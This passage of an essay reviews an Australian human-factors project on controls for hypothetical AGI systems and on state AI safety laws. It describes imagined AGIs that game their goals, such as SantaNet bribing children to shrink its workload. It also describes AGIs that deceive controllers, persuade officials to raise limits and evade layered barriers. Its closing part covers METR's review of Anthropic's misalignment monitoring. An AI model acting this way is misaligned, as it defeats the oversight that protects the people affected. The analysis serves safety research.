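The discipline has been more active since then. The University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Charting a safer path for AI* describes four workshop sessions that the US National Academies held on human and organisational factors in AI risk. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body with over 3,000 members, urged Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation, healthcare and other critical uses unless it has been tested and people can oversee it. Hancock's objection still stands, because his prediction was about the discipline's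 effect, and workshops and appeals to Congress are evidence only of effort. Even in medicine, where the discipline is well established, the University of Sydney's *Advancing AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support* says that designers of AI tools for clinical decisions have not adequately considered it.

McLean, who led the MILTON study, criticised the methods because most produce a static picture of a system and take a long time to apply, while an AGI would keep learning. He doubted that methods built around a hierarchy of control would suit future systems, and wanted simulations that analysts could run many times. By contrast, *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, a preprint on human factors and AGI, models alignment as a hierarchical control problem.

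AI has weakened McLean's complaint about how long the analysis takes. Carden suggested in the 2023 paper that AI could handle the large amount of analysis, and researchers have since used a structured prompt to generate thousands of risk scenarios for workplace agents. But a faster analysis still describes a system at only one point in time, and it goes out of date sooner when the system changes more often.

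McLean also questioned whether theories of human teamwork apply to teams that include machines. In a 2026 review listed on Read's UniSC profile, Salmon, McLean, Read, Cooke and others found 38 articles that applied a leading model of teamwork. None applied it to teams of humans and autonomous machines, so McLean's question remains open for that model.

### Read's work on AI since 2024

Much of Read's recent work concerns existing AI. In November 2025 she became an investigator in a national research centre on AI tools for clinical decisions. Melissa Baysari leads the A$3 million centre, according to the University of Sydney's *Digital health human factors research group*. Read is also an investigator on a grant from June 2026 for "a dynamic model" of safety in road transport. This sounds like the kind of method McLean asked for, though the grant's title doesn't mention AI.

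In the August 2025 interview, Read calls AI "more of a black box" than earlier automation, because people may not know why it made a decision. She wants designers to consider how people and AI will work together, as well as what the AI can do alone. She says people can respond to unexpected events in ways automation can't, and gives the example of the crew who crash-landed a crippled airliner at Sioux City in 1989. These remarks are hard to compare with her 2023 answer, which was about machines that have outgrown human supervision. She doesn't mention extinction, but an aviation magazine was asking her about safety systems, so the omission is no sign that she has changed her mind.

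## Controls on developers, on the AI and on the wider system

The Australian Research Council project's web page lists three types of controls that AGI needs. Some apply to designers and developers, so that they build safe systems. Others are built into the AGI, such as "common sense", morals, operating procedures and decision rules. The rest apply to the wider system around it and include regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure.

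The team sorted controls into these three types before it modelled anything. Salmon and colleagues used the scheme in their 2019 article and proposed the same types five years later in the Executor study. The scheme sorts controls but provides no evidence about which ones work. It is still a reminder to people who think only about an AI's goals that a road authority or a maintenance crew can also prevent harm.

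The project also promised guidance for four audiences. Its more concrete proposals come from the MILTON study and from lists that Salmon published in 2023 and 2025. Sorted roughly by who would have to act, they look like this:

| Audience | Measures | Where they act |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Limits on how far one goal can override another, trade-off rules, tolerance of missing data, access to the AI's plans and reasoning | Inside the AGI |
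| Organisations | Risk assessment, training, supervision, emergency procedures | The wider system |
| Regulators | Standards, codes of practice, testing and certification, incident reporting | Developers and the wider system |
| Governments | Laws, research, education | Developers and the wider system |

### A worked example: SantaNet

In December 2020 Salmon, Read and three colleagues applied the scheme to a deliberately silly case in *The ghost of Christmas yet to come*, an article for general readers in The Conversation. They imagined replacing Santa with SantaNet, an AGI whose goal is to deliver gifts to all the world's deserving children in one night.

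SantaNet might put children under covert surveillance all year to decide who deserves a gift. With about two billion children under 14, it would have good reason to shorten the list, and it could do so by raising the standard for "good" or even giving children incentives to misbehave. It might use up the Earth's resources making toys, and mine huge amounts of coal to give to naughty children. On Christmas Eve it might encounter closed airspace, an attacker or a startled parent. Hackers could use its surveillance for their own ends. Other AGIs working on climate change or food might conflict with it, or agree with it that there are too many people.

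The authors propose, in a single sentence, to address these hazards with regulations on AGI designers, moral principles and decision rules inside the AGI, and regulations, operating procedures and engineering controls in the technology and infrastructure around it. They don't match any control to any hazard, and doing so is harder than their brief proposal makes it seem.

SantaNet could cut its workload by shrinking the list of good children. A decision rule could keep the standard for good behaviour constant, but SantaNet could still bribe children to fall below it. If bribes were banned, it would look for another way to cut the workload. A better solution is to treat every child without a gift as a failure by SantaNet, however the child behaved. That changes SantaNet's goal, so it is a decision for whoever commissioned the system, and it means giving up the naughty list.

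An air traffic system that closes its airspace to SantaNet's drones is an engineering control in another technology, and it operates whatever morals SantaNet has. But the closure threatens delivery before sunrise, and the authors list it as one of the dangerous moments. A barrier outside the AGI stops it only if the AGI accepts being stopped or can't find a way around, so some controls in the wider system depend on controls inside the AI.

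### What designers could build in

McLean and colleagues expect that MILTON would constantly have to choose between its many tasks. It might rank them, drop some, or merge several into tasks that make no sense to the people working with it. McLean and colleagues suggest setting minimum and maximum priority levels or using trade-off algorithms, but they don't explain how either would work.

In a simple version, MILTON would score each plan by multiplying its effect on each goal by a weight and adding up the results:

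score = (safety weight × change in safety) + (efficiency weight × change in efficiency) + …

Suppose designers set a minimum weight of 0.4 for safety and a maximum of 0.3 for efficiency, and MILTON uses those weights. A plan that loses three points of safety and gains five of efficiency scores −1.2 + 1.5 = +0.3, so MILTON adopts it and accepts more crashes. The limits mean that a plan needs a larger efficiency gain to offset lost safety, but they don't forbid the trade. To forbid it, designers would need a separate rule, such as rejecting any plan that is likely to increase deaths, however well it scores.

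The maximum weight for safety matters too, because without one the best plan could be to close the roads. That is similar to the team's forecast that MILTON would recommend abolishing them. Choosing a weight between the two limits means judging how many injuries a faster journey is worth. Road authorities already make that judgement when they set speed limits, mostly without saying so. MILTON's designers would have to write it down as a number, but McLean and colleagues don't propose one or say who should choose it.

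Their advice on missing data is more practical. They want complete and varied training data, enough common-sense knowledge for the AI to judge whether its data is accurate, designs that tolerate gaps and surprises, and human feedback on the AI's inferences. Complete data is the least realistic of these, because nobody has records of a kind of crash that hasn't happened yet. But engineers could test how well today's traffic software tolerates gaps. If a group of cameras stops sending data, the software should report the crash rate as unknown, rather than assume there were no crashes. Engineers could use the MILTON study's list of broken links to choose which feeds to cut in these tests, which may be the best use for a list that gives no probabilities.

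McLean and colleagues note, however, that systems like MILTON would depend on widespread monitoring, and they question how much surveillance society will accept. Many of MILTON's hazards disappear if more data gets through, but SantaNet's problems begin with collecting too much. A designer would have to decide which data to keep from the system, even when that data would prevent crashes.

Even if controllers had the access to MILTON's plans that McLean and colleagues want, they would see only what MILTON chose to show them. They could compare each stated plan with what the signs and vehicles then did, using records that MILTON can't edit. That would expose a slow deception, such as a hidden campaign against human drivers, in time to act, but it wouldn't help against a sudden command to thousands of cars.

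### What organisations could do

In 2023 Salmon wrote that organisations using AGI would need new policies, risk assessments, supervisory arrangements, emergency procedures, and training for human and nonhuman workers. Stanton recommended ordinary change management, which meant planning for likely scenarios, testing, continuing to review, and being able to reverse the change if the risks aren't under control.

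Rolling back is the most concrete of these measures and probably the hardest to keep available. For MILTON, it means that people can run the signals and signs without it. The road authority would have to pay for a manual backup as well as MILTON, with staff who remember how to run it, working equipment and regular drills. After ten years without incident, the backup would look wasteful. Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because the better MILTON performs, the less practice its human replacements get.

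Organisations that build dangerous machines already have thorough safety processes, so Salmon and colleagues could plausibly leave most of the Executor's poor-performance risks to them. If a sensor misreads a target or a data link drops out, engineers can measure the shortfall against a written requirement, fix the fault and test again before anyone flies the aircraft.

Each of the other four categories undermines some part of that routine. When the goal is wrong, the requirement is wrong too, and the aircraft can still pass its tests. A system that grows more intelligent after delivery is no longer the one the engineers tested. Enfeeblement affects the people around the aircraft over many years, so no acceptance test will find it. Over-control, on either reading of the term, is a problem in the relationship between people and the AGI, not a faulty part. These are reasonable grounds for calling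 for new controls, which still have to be developed.

Controls for designers also have no effect unless the designers know about them and act on them. In their 2022 paper on the same aircraft, Salmon and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence of their discipline contributing to AGI development programs.

### Regulators, governments and every interaction

In his February 2025 article *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, Salmon argued that regulation is crucial but only part of what is needed. The other parts he listed were codes of practice, standards, research, education and training, performance measurement, security and privacy controls, and systems for reporting and learning from incidents. He considered the European Union's AI Act a step in the right direction but said it still needed a huge amount of work.

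Salmon wrote during the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where sixty countries, including Australia, signed a declaration for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A declaration like this is not a control, since nobody tests or certifies anything because of it.

His boldest argument was that safety controls must cover "all interactions within the system", not only the AI. He was thinking of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy and increasingly deal with one another. SantaNet's meeting with the other AGIs is an example. Each system might be acceptable alone, and the danger would come from a conflict or an agreement between them. Testing SantaNet by itself would never reveal that danger.

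The demand cannot be met literally, because nobody can design and maintain a separate control for each of the 546 links in MILTON's social network, and adding a 34th agent could create another 66. A regulator would need rules that cover many links at once. For example, it could require every automated system on the roads to obey the same stop command or to record the messages it sends to other systems. To choose these rules well, the regulator would need to know which interactions are dangerous, but the MILTON study looked for risks only in MILTON's own interactions.

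Other researchers now study loss of control in a similar way. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control and feedback across a whole system. A 2026 essay, *Engineering a Safer World*, starts from the idea that safety is a property of systems. Its author did this kind of risk modelling at the British government's AI safety institute in 2024. Safety engineers held these ideas long before the Australian project, so the resemblance is not evidence that the project influenced this work.

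### The missing tests

According to the project's page, the team would design and test controls of each type and give researchers and practitioners guidelines for using them. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, Salmon wrote that the team was "currently developing recommendations for a suite of controls". The MILTON study ends its discussion of loss of control by calling for further research to develop controls, and the Executor study, published after the grant had ended, makes a similar call. A brief search found no later project papers that tested controls or issued the guidelines. The closest match, a January 2025 study by King, Read and Salmon, concerns brain–computer interfaces.

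This gap is disappointing because the team had the networks ready, and the last step of its 2019 procedure, running the model again with the new controls, would have been an easy first test. For MILTON, the researchers could have added a separate channel from the vehicles to the human controllers, broken the link that carries MILTON's plans, and checked whether the controllers would still find out in time. A test on paper can't prove that a control works on a real AI, but it can show that a control leaves a hazard untouched or creates a new one.

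Without such tests, many of the proposals only name a type of control. A forum post called *Controlling AGI Risk* makes a similar case for putting controls throughout society, and one reader replied that it boils down to "Someone will have to do something." That criticism is fair for proposals that list "training" or "codes of practice" without indicating what either should contain. It would be too harsh on the MILTON study, which at least tells designers to limit priorities and expose the AI's plans.

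### Who would enforce them

Current laws are narrower and much more specific than the project's scheme. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risk, including loss of control. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

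These laws specify who must act and by when, which the project's lists don't. They also let a regulator enforce two of Salmon's items, incident reporting and outside evaluation. The New York penalty is small, however. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company above the threshold.

The laws mostly cover the project's first type of control, controls on developers. They would not require a road authority that handed its traffic signals to an AI to train its staff or keep a manual system running. Another difficulty is that the state government would own MILTON, so a state regulator would have to police its own government, which would also be defending the system to voters.

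According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, two sets of rules for AI developers, SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, don't define loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. For AI that companies use internally, the paper proposes asking whether people can still reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes the AI makes to code. A regulator could check each of these four abilities separately. By that standard, MILTON's controllers would be losing control as soon as they stopped receiving its plans, even if the off switch still worked.

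### Against a more capable AI

*Controlling AGI Risk* argues that existing controls rely on human attributes, and that jail, fines and disapproval are unreliable deterrents for an AI. The state laws avoid part of this objection because they penalise companies, which respond to fines. But fines help only while the company can still correct its AI.

The post's more useful suggestion is to limit what an AI can sense and do. For example, a road sign could have a built-in maximum speed that no message from MILTON can change. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to understand MILTON's reasoning, so it should last longer than a rule that people approve every plan. However, MILTON could persuade an official to raise the maximum.

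Safety engineers usually compensate for weak barriers by combining several. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. Independence is a fair assumption for a worn cable and a tired operator, but a poor one when an AI is looking for a way past the barriers. Whatever lets it deceive its supervisors may also let it deceive the auditors and persuade the official. Hancock expected an AGI to try to remove any limits that people set, and the project's proposals do not address this problem.

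Evidence about current systems is not very reassuring either. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An AI more capable than its overseers would not have the limits that METR was relying on.

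METR also saw examples that the public version omits, and they led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the published documents, which are the main thing SB 53 provides, would have trusted the monitoring more than METR did.
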